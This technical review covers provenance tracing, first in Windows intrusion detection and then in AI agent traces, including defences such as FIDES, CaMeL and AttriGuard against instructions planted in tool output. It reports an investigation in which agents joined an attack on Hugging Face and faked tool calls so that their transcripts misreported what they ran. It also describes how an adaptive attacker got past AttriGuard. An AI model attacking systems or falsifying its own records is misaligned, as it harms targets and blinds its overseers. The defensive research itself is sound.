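| Files and other data objects linked to the best-connected process | Over 290,000 | Under 8,000 |
| Data objects linked to the median process | 7 | 0 |

The Windows figures pool five computers, four of them desktops in daily use, so the operating system probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

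### A three-week attack on six machines

The study ran from April 19 to May 10, 2024. Four graduate students used Windows 10 workstations for their everyday work. The network also had a Linux file server and a Windows domain controller, which checked the workstations' logins. All six machines ran the Carbon Black sensor.

After a week and a half of normal use, another student began an attack based on a published simulation of the hacking group Carbanak. The attacker broke into one workstation, moved through the file server to the domain controller, and reached the other three workstations over the following days, while their users kept working.

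For each machine, the researchers traced forward from the network address that the attack came from and backward from the attack's effects, such as files left behind and connections to the next victim. The attack graph contained only what appeared in both traces.

The Linux server's graph had 33 nodes and 53 edges, while the domain controller's had 3,173 nodes and 6,360 edges. Both machines ran the same sensor, so the missing reads and writes can't alone explain the difference. Liu and colleagues attribute it to Windows, arguing that the two servers had roughly comparable workloads. The connectivity figures support this, but the comparison covers only one server of each kind, and the two did different jobs.

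### Four filters

The first filter treats some Windows services as part of the kernel and ignores all their events. To choose them, the researchers ranked processes by how many other processes they exchanged messages with, discarded those outside trusted system folders, and read the Windows documentation for the rest. A service qualified if its sessions with different programs were independent and a session couldn't pass data to or from a file or connection. They found 80 such services, including the Windows Defender antivirus engine, which exchanges messages with every process.

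Other services, such as the file manager (explorer.exe) and the login service (lsass.exe), handle each request separately but do pass data along. For these, the second filter follows only events within two seconds of the event that led the trace to the service. This is a simple form of execution partitioning that needs no changes to the programs.

The researchers also apply the time limit to msedge.exe, which they call a network service although it is the Edge browser. In the earlier phishing case, timing did not reliably indicate what Firefox was doing. A two-second window could include many harmless connections, and it could remove a true link if the browser took longer to save a file.

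The third filter merges files and registry entries with similar paths. Windows paths often contain random strings, which the filter detects by their unusual letter frequencies and sequences and replaces with placeholders. This reduced the number of distinct path components from 967,174 to 196,225. A language-processing model then turned about 4 million paths into vectors, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 10,000 groups. The graph shows each group as one node.

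The fourth filter removes files and registry entries that only one process accessed, since they can't have carried data to another process. LogGC removes temporary files for a similar reason. However, the filter would also remove a confidential document that only the intruder's program opened, so an investigator would need the unfiltered graph to see what the intruder read.

The table shows the number of nodes under each filter alone and under all four, followed by the change in edges.

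| Machine | No filter | Services ignored | Two-second limit | Similar paths merged | Single-process data removed | All four | Edges before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux file server | 33 | – | – | – | – | – | 53 |
| Domain controller | 3,173 | 531 | 2,410 | 1,728 | 574 | 248 | 6,360 → 478 |
| Workstation 1 | 6,597 | 6,246 | 6,149 | 2,104 | 1,015 | 159 | 12,930 → 316 |
| Workstation 2 | 5,755 | 1,463 | 4,641 | 1,385 | 463 | 130 | 11,210 → 249 |
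| Workstation 3 | 24,124 | 4,592 | 21,931 | 4,853 | 4,893 | 527 | 47,793 → 1,154 |
| Workstation 4 | 6,083 | 1,620 | 5,181 | 2,379 | 1,489 | 436 | 11,258 → 999 |

Together, the filters removed 91–98% of the edges, though their individual effects varied widely. Ignoring services removed 83% of the domain controller's nodes but only 5% of the first workstation's. Merging similar paths removed no edges, so it makes the graph easier to look at without removing false links.

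The third workstation's graph still had 527 nodes after filtering, which Liu and colleagues consider too many to interpret easily. The unfiltered graph was too large for their software to draw. The attack on this machine was the longest of the six because of operational problems. Even the smallest filtered Windows graph has about four times as many nodes as the Linux one.

### What the filters could miss

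Liu and colleagues compared the graphs with the attack's timeline and found every step still present and connected, which is good evidence that the filters worked for this attack. But the team had chosen the two-second limit because it kept the attacks in their own data connected, and an attack with longer pauses might not stay connected. They also didn't count how many of the remaining nodes belonged to the attack, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

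For these filters, the researchers assume that attackers haven't taken control of the system services. They argue that an attacker would first need higher privileges, which would also be enough to compromise the sensor. For this reason, they left the Google and Adobe update programs unfiltered, although both exchanged huge numbers of messages and appeared in some of the attack graphs.

This argument is weaker for explorer.exe, which normally runs with the user's own privileges. Malware running as that user may be able to insert code into it without gaining more privileges, which is the risk Gui and colleagues had warned about. If the inserted code waited more than two seconds before acting, the second filter could cut the path.

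Errors in the filters could also affect other research. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on ATLASv2. The labels they used to identify attack processes are based on these tracing rules. If the rules drop a malicious process, a detector that correctly flags it would appear to raise a false alarm.

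Windows also gives each login session an identifier, which offers another way to divide activity. *HADES* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that traces activity within one session and follows it to another machine only through the login that connects the two sessions, instead of following every network connection.

HADES doesn't require changes to programs, but it must correct some identifiers because Windows sometimes assigns new activity to an old session. A session that lasts all day can still mix many unrelated tasks. HADES starts from suspicious logins, so it doesn't cover attacks confined to one computer.

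### Linking alerts instead of raw events

An investigator may not need to see every event if the sensor has already flagged the suspicious ones. Hassan, Bates and Marino (2020), in *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, present RapSheet, which builds a graph of alerts in four steps:

1. It marks the events in an ordinary provenance graph that triggered alerts.
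2. It finds each alert that has no earlier alert in its backward trace.
3. It traces forward from that alert and keeps only the paths that contain alerts.
4. It removes the ordinary events and arranges the alerts in time order.

RapSheet then scores each group of alerts. An individual alert's score is

2 × severity + likelihood,

where both values range from 1 to 5. RapSheet looks for the longest series of alerts that follows the usual order of an attack, such as gaining privileges, exploring the network and moving to another machine. It multiplies their scores, so three alerts worth 9 points each would give 729.

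The researchers tested RapSheet with Symantec's EDR product on 34 of the company's computers for a week. The product raised 58,096 alerts, of which only 1.9% came from simulated attacks. Many of its rules match actions that both attackers and ordinary users take, such as deleting a file.

RapSheet combined the alerts into 681 groups. Five represented real attack activity, and all five ranked in the top 16. The top-ranked group came from an employee who had compressed sensitive files on several computers and uploaded them to the company's external storage site, which was legitimate but followed the same steps as a theft.

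| Simulated attack | Nodes in the ordinary graph | Nodes in the alert graph |
|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 1,541 | 13 |
| APT3 | 15,979 | 6 |
| Data theft | 247 | 20 |

These graphs are small enough to read, but RapSheet still relies on the ordinary graph to connect alerts, so false dependencies can join unrelated alerts. One harmless group contained 52,403 alerts, about 90% of the total. Hassan and colleagues don't say how many of the links in that group were false.

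They also had to add a log of the messages that Windows components send one another, because without it many attack paths broke wherever a program acted through a service. The six-machine study removed the same kind of message for its 80 chosen services. Keeping all such messages connects much of the machine, though real attacks would be lost without them.

RapSheet can also extend short retention periods. Symantec's product kept 1 GB of events per computer by default, enough for a few days or perhaps a week. RapSheet deletes a file or a finished process if it has no alert attached and none in its backward trace. This removed 63% of edges on average, so the same space could hold 2.7 times as much history.

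However, if the sensor misses an early step in the attack, this deletion can break the link to later alerts. The rule also assumes that an event ends at its recorded time. That assumption would be unsafe with Carbon Black's records, because a process could write to a deleted file again after an alert without producing a new event.

### What companies want and what they can afford

For *Are we there yet?* (2023), Dong, Li and colleagues interviewed ten security managers, most of them at Chinese organizations. Five worked for companies that sold EDR products and five for organizations that used them. All ten thought provenance made EDR more effective, mainly because the graphs made alerts easier to interpret. Two of the vendors and two of the users had already adopted provenance.

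The managers objected mainly to the cost. One manager had tried provenance-based detection for a customer with 1,200 computers. It needed 800 MB of server memory for each computer, and the test server ran out of memory after 40 computers.

Dong and colleagues then surveyed security engineers and received 37 usable responses. The table compares the engineers' most common requirements with the results of three detectors on data from more than 300 computers in ordinary use. UNICORN detects attacks from summaries of the whole graph, while the other two look for suspicious paths.

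| Measure | Requirement | HOLMES | ProvDetector | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes per alert graph | Under 50 | 81 | 5 | 17,853 |
| Alerts per computer per day | Under 0.1 | 12.1 | 56.3 | 0.13 |
| Server memory per computer | Under 20 MB | 84 MB | 240 MB | 219 MB |

None of the detectors met all three requirements. ProvDetector produced small graphs but far too many alerts, and UNICORN did the opposite. The 50-node limit is also well below the 130–527 nodes left in the filtered Windows graphs.

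The engineers wanted logging to slow a computer by less than 3%. Dong and colleagues found that auditd increased the processing time of the web server Nginx by 226% on average, and by 821% in the worst configuration. LTTng, a lighter logging tool, added 15% on average. Programs that mostly perform calculations slowed down much less.

Doing more of the detection on the monitored computers reduces the load on the server. Dong, Wang and colleagues report in *DISTDET* that such a system had run for more than six months on over 22,000 computers belonging to more than 50 customers, and had identified over 900 real attacks. This shows that companies can use provenance at this scale, but the number of attacks the system missed is unknown.

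Real computers are also less predictable than the machines in public test datasets. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used data from two commercial security services with about 15,000 users. In one of the DARPA datasets, over 96% of processes had fewer than 20% unfamiliar events. On a real computer the figure was about 65%, and around a fifth of processes had only unfamiliar events. This is a problem for PrioTracker and NoDoze, which treat rare events as suspicious.

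Xiao and colleagues also trained five detectors on one operating system and tested them on the other. A standard measure of how well the detectors separated malicious from harmless activity fell by 38% on average. When user activity changed frequently, three of the detectors falsely flagged more than 23% of harmless items. The researchers' proposed fix lowered the false-positive rate from about 25% to 10% and cut the manual work by two-thirds.

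Even a correct alert may not help much with an investigation. When Guerra and colleagues retested several detectors on the DARPA data, some found the attacks but identified too few of the processes involved for an investigator to reconstruct what had happened.

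## Whether records of AI agents have the same structure

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by choosing actions, such as searching the web or sending an email, and reading the results. If an agent does something harmful, an investigator will want to work backward from the action, as after a break-in. The record available for this is the agent trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, lists what a trace can contain: instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, reads and writes of stored memory, messages between agents, and final answers.

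The items in an agent's trace are in order, but the order doesn't show which earlier items a step relied on. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026), which presents a graph format for agent runs, gives the example of an agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes in between, the confirmation is wrong even though every step ran correctly. An investigator needs a link from the price to the confirmation, which the trace doesn't contain.

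### A pipeline of three agents

Suppose a company uses three agents to write reports for its clients. Each job has five steps:

1. A client's request reaches the researcher agent.
2. The researcher calls a search tool, which returns three web pages.
3. The researcher adds its findings to a notes file.
4. The writer agent reads the notes file and sends a draft to the sender agent.
5. The sender emails the report to the client.

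Each job has four outside inputs: the request and the three pages. An investigator can find which of them could have affected the email by applying the conservative rule to each model's context, the text the model receives when the software calls it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a security system that applies the rule using security labels. A model's response takes the labels of every message and tool description in the context. The paper calls this sound, meaning that it misses no flow, but possibly too conservative.

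First, suppose that every agent starts each job with an empty context and the company clears the notes file between jobs. A backward trace from the 20th email goes through the draft and the findings to four outside inputs. After 1,000 jobs, a trace would still lead to four.

Now suppose that the agents keep their contexts and that the notes file keeps growing. The 20th email then has 80 candidate causes, and 76 of them came from other jobs. Over all 20 emails, the number of candidate pairs is

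4 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 840,

compared with 80 when every job starts fresh. This is the same growth as in a long-running process.

A single part that carries over between jobs is enough to cause it:

| What carries over | How earlier jobs could affect the 20th email | Candidate causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | They can't | 4 |
| The researcher's context | Its findings may draw on all 20 requests and 60 pages | 80 |
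| The notes file | The writer reads the findings from all 20 jobs | 80 |
| The writer's context | It still contains the earlier findings | 80 |
| The sender's context | It still contains the earlier drafts | 80 |

Giving every agent a fresh context therefore achieves nothing here if the writer still reads an old notes file.

An investigator can also draw finer links. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a graph with one node for the user's prompt and one for each tool call, and attaches each link to a single argument of a call. If the source of an argument is unknown, *Agent-Sentry* treats it as hostile. The address on an email might come straight from the client's request, so a trace of the address could leave out the web pages. The body of the email is harder to trace because a model wrote it from everything in its context.

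### The parts compared with an operating system

The pipeline's parts have close counterparts on an ordinary computer:

| Agent system | Operating system | Effect on a backward trace |
|---|---|---|
| A context kept for many jobs | A long-running process | Each output may depend on every earlier input |
| A fresh context for each job | A new process for each request | Inputs from different jobs stay apart |
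| A notes file, stored memory or message board | A shared file | A reader may depend on every earlier writer |
| An agent that passes messages between others | A central service | Unrelated work meets in one place |
| A tool call | A system call | The log shows what went in and out |

This comparison is inferred from how the systems work, but software designers have built on the same idea. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that runs each agent as a process with its own memory, message queue and child processes. Agents can fork, wait and exit, as ordinary processes do. The software also attaches labels and source references to data as it moves between agents. Most agent traces have no such references, so an investigator has to work out the links afterward.

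### Boundaries and contents

An agent trace already marks where each turn and tool call begins and ends, whereas BEEP had to search for the boundaries between units of work.

Turn boundaries are of limited help in tracing dependencies, because the software in a typical agent sends the accumulated context back to the model at every turn. Turn 20 can therefore use something that arrived in turn 1. The boundary shows when an input arrived, but not which later turns used it. A job that starts with a fresh context is much closer to one of BEEP's units.

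A bigger advantage is that agent traces, unlike system-call logs, often include the full text of messages and tool results. If the 20th email gives a sales figure that appears on only one of the 60 pages, that page is probably the source.

Matching text won't find every influence, though, because a model can paraphrase a page, or a page can change the model's decision without any of its words appearing in the output. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that deletes a file. The deletion looks the same in a system log whether the user asked for it or the agent followed text that an attacker planted in a document.

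Li and colleagues propose a graph that also includes the agent's goals, reasoning and decisions. An auditor finds a suspicious point, traces backward to its source and forward to its effects, and then checks details such as permissions. King and Chen's tools work similarly, but with this graph the auditor can also trace an attack that enters an agent's memory in one session and affects it in another. Li and colleagues tested the graph on four staged attack scenarios, so it's unclear how large it would become over months of ordinary use.

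### Weak links instead of false ones

An ordinary program can read a file and then do nothing with it. An analyst can sometimes trace the program's instructions to show that nothing from the file reached the output. This is much harder with a language model because of how it combines the text in its context.

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A transformer moves information between tokens through components called attention heads. When a head works on one token, it gives each token up to that point a score s and turns the scores into weights:

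wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

An attention head computes its weights with an exponential, which is never zero, so every token the head can attend to gets some weight. Some models have layers that cannot attend to distant text, but their other layers can still carry information from it.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sightline* that a small change to one token can alter an attention head's output at a later token by at most the attention weight between the two tokens times a local factor. They also prove that an input with a low weight can still decide the model's output. Conversely, an input with a high weight may have no effect. In one of their examples, the model attended to both the user's query and a separator between parts of the prompt, but only the query affected the answer.

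The 76 inputs from other jobs therefore differ from a file whose data never left a program's memory. Any that are still in a model's context enter the calculation. Most of the links are probably weak, meaning that removing the input would leave the email unchanged or alter a few words. This too is an inference, and the strength of the links would differ between models and tasks.

A weak link is almost as unhelpful to an investigator as a false one, but it's harder to rule out. Suppose a page from job 3 contained a planted instruction to copy every report to an outside address. The instruction might have no visible effect for 16 jobs until the model follows it in job 20. An investigator who had dismissed old pages as background would miss the cause.

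### What researchers have measured

Xu and colleagues measured how often an input has no visible effect on a model's output. They took prompts from 2,103 families of open-source software projects, filled in the blanks with plausible values, and ran them on four models. Three other models judged whether each output reflected each input. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs had no visible effect, so the conservative rule was correct for the other 86–88%.

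That is far better than the rule's results on command-line tools, where Jeyaraman and Atallah found false-link rates from about 32% to 96%. But these prompts had fewer than two inputs each on average, and programmers had chosen those inputs for the task. A context that holds material from 20 jobs would probably contain a much larger share of irrelevant inputs. Xu and colleagues also examined 120 turns in which an agent called a tool. These had 517 inputs, or about 4.3 per turn, which is still far fewer than the 80 in the pipeline.

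Zhao measured links across whole runs. If each of a run's n steps depended on every earlier step, the run would have n(n − 1)/2 links. In six collections of agent runs, the links that Zhao recovered from the traces were typically between 0.1% and 1.8% of that maximum. For a run of 100 steps, that is about 5 to 89 of 4,950 possible links. In a seventh collection, with 126 failed runs, Zhao assumed that each step used everything before it, so every run had the maximum number of links.

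The low figures depend heavily on how Zhao drew the links, so they don't show that agents ignore most of their context. For files and web pages, for example, Zhao linked a step only to the most recent earlier step that had used the same file or page, which leaves out everything else the model had read. Zhao also says that these links show shared access but don't prove that one step relied on the other.

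Zhao also rewired the links so that each step depended on the same number of earlier steps as before, but on different ones. The rewired graphs predicted which runs would fail about as well as the original graphs did. So the test provides no evidence that the original links pointed to the right steps, though they may have.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tracks the spread of untrusted data by looking for reworded text and influence on decisions as well as copied text. In 400 test scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks, it was substantially better than FIDES, another tracker, at detecting flows from untrusted sources to sensitive actions. The comparison doesn't show how large a conservative trace would become.

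Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, ran simulations without a language model. In the basic setup, five agents shared a task of 20 tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data. Once an agent had handled sensitive data, the simulation marked the agent and everything it passed on as sensitive. With four sensitive calls, sending messages through a central agent raised the share of marked calls by about five percentage points compared with direct communication.

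Using more agents reduced the spread of marks, because each agent had its own context. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. But marks still spread when agents sent each other only the messages the task required, because those messages carried the marks. Gregory and colleagues leave measurements of real agents to future work.

No one appears to have directly measured dependency explosion in agent traces. To do so, researchers would need to record agents that keep their contexts and memory for days or weeks, trace their actions backward under the conservative rule, and check how many of the links mattered. Existing results come from single prompts, short runs, constructed scenarios and simulations.

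### Tracing influence among 1,200 agents

One investigation shows the problem at a large scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to reconstruct what the agents had done and why.

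OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. If every agent had read the whole board, the conservative rule would connect 1,200 agents to 70,000 messages and files, or 84 million pairs. The real number would be lower, because agents arrived at different times and didn't read everything, but it would still be far too large for three people to check.

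To trace messages to the agents that wrote them, the investigators had an AI model search the transcripts for the action behind each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact tool call for 93 and a likely source for six more. In an earlier check, before OpenAI provided the larger set, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts and identified the agents behind just 3 of 15 messages about the attack.

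To find which messages had mattered, the investigators had a model go through each context window, the part of a transcript that an agent could see at one time. The model picked the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important messages the agent had read, counting a message as read only if the agent had done something significant with it. The investigators then matched writers with readers.

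The model also scored each read from 1 to 5 by how much it had changed what the agent did. For some of the analysis, METR squared these scores, so a message that scored 5 counted 25 times as much as one that scored 1. Like the ranking methods for system logs, this approach keeps the strongest links and drops the rest. An agent that was influenced by many minor messages would be hard to recognize from ten reads per window.

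The text of the transcripts sometimes settled questions that timing could not. On July 9, one agent created a mailbox on the board where others could leave it messages, and a second agent did the same about five hours later. Under the conservative rule, the first mailbox would count as a possible cause of the second if the second agent had read that part of the board. But the second agent described a mailbox as a new convention in its recorded reasoning, and METR concluded that it had probably thought of the idea independently. Later, another agent inspected an existing mailbox and wrote that it would use the same convention, which is good evidence of copying.

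The investigators also had to work out the order of events, because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the known times were often close together, which made the test easier, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. An error of even a minute could reverse the order of two messages, making a reply look like the cause of the message it answered.

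The record also had gaps and false entries. METR estimates it covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest disappeared when the agents' working environments reset, and agents also communicated elsewhere. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the cases METR found were small tests. An agent that can do this can mislead anyone who relies on its trace, as a compromised program can by misreporting its units.

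The analysis took six days at OpenAI's offices and about $400,000 worth of AI model use. METR says its AI analysts were often unreliable. One overlooked a lot of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which could have affected their judgments of why it acted.

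The investigators had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they couldn't rerun one of those agents without a particular message to see whether it would still have joined the attack.

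## Narrowing the causes of an agent's action

METR's investigators had to pick out the influential messages after the fact. Designers can make this easier by keeping an agent's inputs separate while it runs.

The simplest way to narrow the causes is to give each job a fresh context. In the three-agent pipeline, this cut the candidate causes of the 20th email from 80 to 4, provided the company also cleared the notes file. But the four inputs to a single job still share a context, so whatever the model writes next may depend on all of them. Handing part of the job to a new agent doesn't necessarily separate them either. In Zhang's Agent libOS, messages keep their labels when they pass between agents, so an agent can't make untrusted data look trusted by sending it through a helper.

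### How one label spreads

FIDES labels every message to show whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the model uses several messages, FIDES combines their labels so that every restriction still applies. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. If any of the messages is untrusted, the combined label is untrusted too.

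A basic agent adds every message to a single conversation. If ℓₜ is the label of message t and Lₜ is the label of the conversation so far, then

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ ⊔ ℓₜ,

where ⊔ stands for the stricter combination. The conversation's label can become stricter but never looser, and the model's next output inherits it. Suppose such an agent writes a report for a client:

| Step | What happens | Label of the new message |
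|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a report for the client | Trusted |
| 2 | The model calls a search tool | Trusted |
| 3 | The tool returns a web page | Untrusted |
| 4 | The model looks up the client's address in the company's records | Untrusted |
| 5 | The records tool returns the address | Untrusted |
| 6 | The model emails the report | Untrusted |

The address comes from the company's own records, but the model retrieved it after reading the web page. The page could have changed which client the model looked up, so the address becomes untrusted too.

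*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) calls this problem "label creep". It is the agent version of dependency explosion, with labels in place of edges. MORSE limits a similar spread by reducing suspicion within seconds. That would be hard to justify for an agent, because a planted instruction can remain in its context for many turns before the model follows it.

### Labels on individual values

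FIDES keeps untrusted data out of the conversation. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data.

If the job requires a summary, a separate model with no access to tools reads the variable and writes the summary to a new variable. The email then has a trusted recipient and an untrusted body, and a security policy can allow that combination. An investigator can trace the recipient to the request and the company's records without including the web page. The body still depends on everything the separate model read.

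Sometimes the agent needs to know something about the hidden data to choose its next step. For example, a user might ask it to create a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict the separate model to answering yes or no and show that answer to the main model. A one-bit answer is too small to carry a planted instruction, but the emails still influence whether the agent creates an event.

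*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each design completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. The policy checks blocked sensitive actions that untrusted data might have influenced, as well as messages that would have revealed confidential data.

| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
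|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic agent, policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The checks halved the number of tasks the basic agent completed, and FIDES recovered only some of the lost tasks. With the checks, both designs stopped every attack in the benchmark, whereas 152 succeeded against the basic agent without them. The basic agent lost no travel tasks because most travel tools could run on untrusted data, so FIDES's variables only made that work harder. Part of FIDES's remaining loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning model o1.

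Better models can't recover every blocked task, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The agent's actions then really depend on untrusted text, so even a correct label leads the policy to block the task.

Hiding data from an agent can also make it decide on less evidence. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the amounts and dates but not the untrusted subject lines. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without looking at its subject line. The benchmark counted this as a success.

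FIDES tracks the data that flows into a tool's arguments, but not what an outsider could infer from the order in which the agent calls its tools. Tracking that too would mean blocking almost any public action once the agent had read a secret. Designers of taint trackers for ordinary programs face the same choice when they decide whether to track influence through branches.

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a less cautious way to spread labels. They estimate which messages influenced the model's response, then have the model write the response again with only those messages in its context. The new response can't draw on the omitted messages, so it doesn't need their labels. If the estimate is wrong, the new response may be worse.

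### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, goes further by fixing the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the report, the program might be:

```
pages = search(topic)
summary = ask_isolated_model("Summarize", pages)
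send_email(client_address, summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program, and an isolated model without tools handles the untrusted text. Each value has tags that record where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these tags against a policy before every tool call.

An investigator can read many of the dependencies from the program. The web pages could have affected the summary but not the decision to send an email, because the planning model never saw them. The conservative rule still applies inside the isolated model, so the summary counts as depending on all the pages. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to several agents working together. Planted text that reaches one agent through another arrives as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted there too.

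Papers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 92 AgentDojo tasks in which CaMeL stopped every attack, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 57.6% to 38.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 59.8% to 37.0% with Llama 3.3 70B. Under attack, the average time per task on Gemini rose from 11 to 165 seconds. By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the reduction comparatively modest. The *AttriGuard* test compared CaMeL with the paper's own method on fairly weak models. The drop in completed tasks will probably be smaller with models that plan and write code better, but a plan made in advance will still suit some tasks badly.

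FIDES and CaMeL can help an investigator only if the agent was already running under them. For other agents, the investigator has to work from the trace.

### Asking about one part of an action

Some links in a trace require no guesswork. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) connects two steps when one writes an item to storage and a later one reads it, or when a tool result contains an identifier, such as a transaction number, and a later call uses it. These links miss a page that changed the agent's decision without supplying an identifier.

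Different parts of an action can also have different causes. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why the agent chose to cancel, while the customer's first message supplied the reservation number. A single list of the most influential steps would not separate the causes of the choice from the source of the number.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, therefore have the investigator ask about one part, such as where the reservation number came from. Their method then ranks the earlier steps:

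1. It describes an alternative action without the part in question, such as going ahead without committing to that reservation number.
2. It gives a small language model the history and a choice between the real action and the alternative.
3. It calculates how sensitive that choice is to each token in the history.
4. It gives extra weight to tokens whose meaning is close to the question.

If a token has sensitivity a and similarity R to the question, its weight is

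w = a × exp(R/τ),

where a smaller τ makes similarity count for more. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' weights divided by the square root of the number of tokens, which keeps long steps from ranking high just because they are long.

This method uses a small model separate from the one that took the action, so it works even when investigators have no access to the agent's own model, as in most of METR's case. But it measures what influences the small model, which may react differently from the agent's model.

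Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about recorded agent runs. For the main test, they combined three small models and used another model to choose a source when the three disagreed. The table shows results for 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1.

| Method | Correct source | All intermediate steps correct | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models combined | 64.5% | 29.8% | 7.4 |
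| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole trace | 60.4% | 30.1% | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 reading the whole trace | 57.1% | 26.7% | 10.5 |

The combined method still chose the wrong source more than a third of the time. Its lead over large models may be temporary, since the comparison didn't include newer models such as GPT-5.6, which the researchers used to draft the benchmark's annotations.

A separate test shows that the rankings depend on the question. Using 40 runs, the researchers kept the action the same but asked about a different kind of cause. They scored how high the rankings placed a given source, with 1 meaning always first. The original source's score fell from 0.67 to 0.36, while the source that answered the new question scored 0.70.

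Every question in the benchmark has exactly one annotated source, so the results don't show how the method handles an action with several sources. Liu and colleagues also say their method recovers the visible basis for an action but doesn't establish what caused it inside the model. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their survey, where they note that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

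### Rerunning a step with changed inputs

An investigator can test whether an input caused an agent's action by changing the input and running the agent again, much as LDX does with ordinary programs. AttriGuard does this before every tool call to protect an agent from planted instructions. It rewrites the text that tools have returned so that it keeps its facts but sounds less like an order, then reruns the current step. For example, an instruction to send a report becomes a remark that the text calls for sending one. AttriGuard allows the original call if the model proposes an equivalent one again, and blocks it otherwise.

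The rerun keeps all the agent's earlier actions unchanged. If the agent started over, small differences in the early steps could change its later actions, and the final comparison would show little about the effect of the rewritten text.

AttriGuard stopped all 882 attack cases in AgentDojo on each of four models, across four kinds of attack. Without attacks, adding AttriGuard raised task completion from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama 3.3 70B. In a further test by He et al., an automated attacker that knew the design tried each of 61 cases up to 200 times. It succeeded in 6.6% of the cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama.

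Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The planted text could simply mention that the site had more information, and the agent would still choose to visit it after the rewriting. The page influenced the agent by supplying the address, but AttriGuard tests only whether the page contained an order. An investigator tracing the source of the visit would have to remove the page entirely.

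**Outputs vary by chance.** A model can respond differently to the same context. He and colleagues used settings meant to make the outputs repeatable and still saw occasional variation. On travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, Llama's completion rate fell by about 20% because AttriGuard mistook some of this variation for an attack. If each harmless call had a 2% chance of failing the test, the chance of at least one false alarm in 18 calls would be

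1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 30%.

A single rerun can therefore mislead an investigator. Suppose an agent sends a suspicious email in 90% of reruns with a web page in its context and in 30% of reruns without it. A single rerun without the page would still have a 30% chance of producing the email, which would make the page look irrelevant. Twenty reruns with the page and twenty without it would produce about 18 and 6 emails respectively, a gap that would rarely occur by chance if the page had no effect.

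Even then, the investigator would know only that the page made the email more likely. The agent would send the email in 90 of 100 runs with the page and in about 30 of 100 without it. So in at least 60 of those 90 runs, the agent would not have sent the email without the page, but nobody can tell whether the real run was one of them.

**Each of several inputs may be enough to cause the action.** As with LDX, changing one input at a time won't identify the cause if two pages contain the same planted instruction, so the investigator has to remove both together. The pipeline's 80 candidate inputs form 3,160 pairs, compared with only 80 single removals, and each test may need many reruns.

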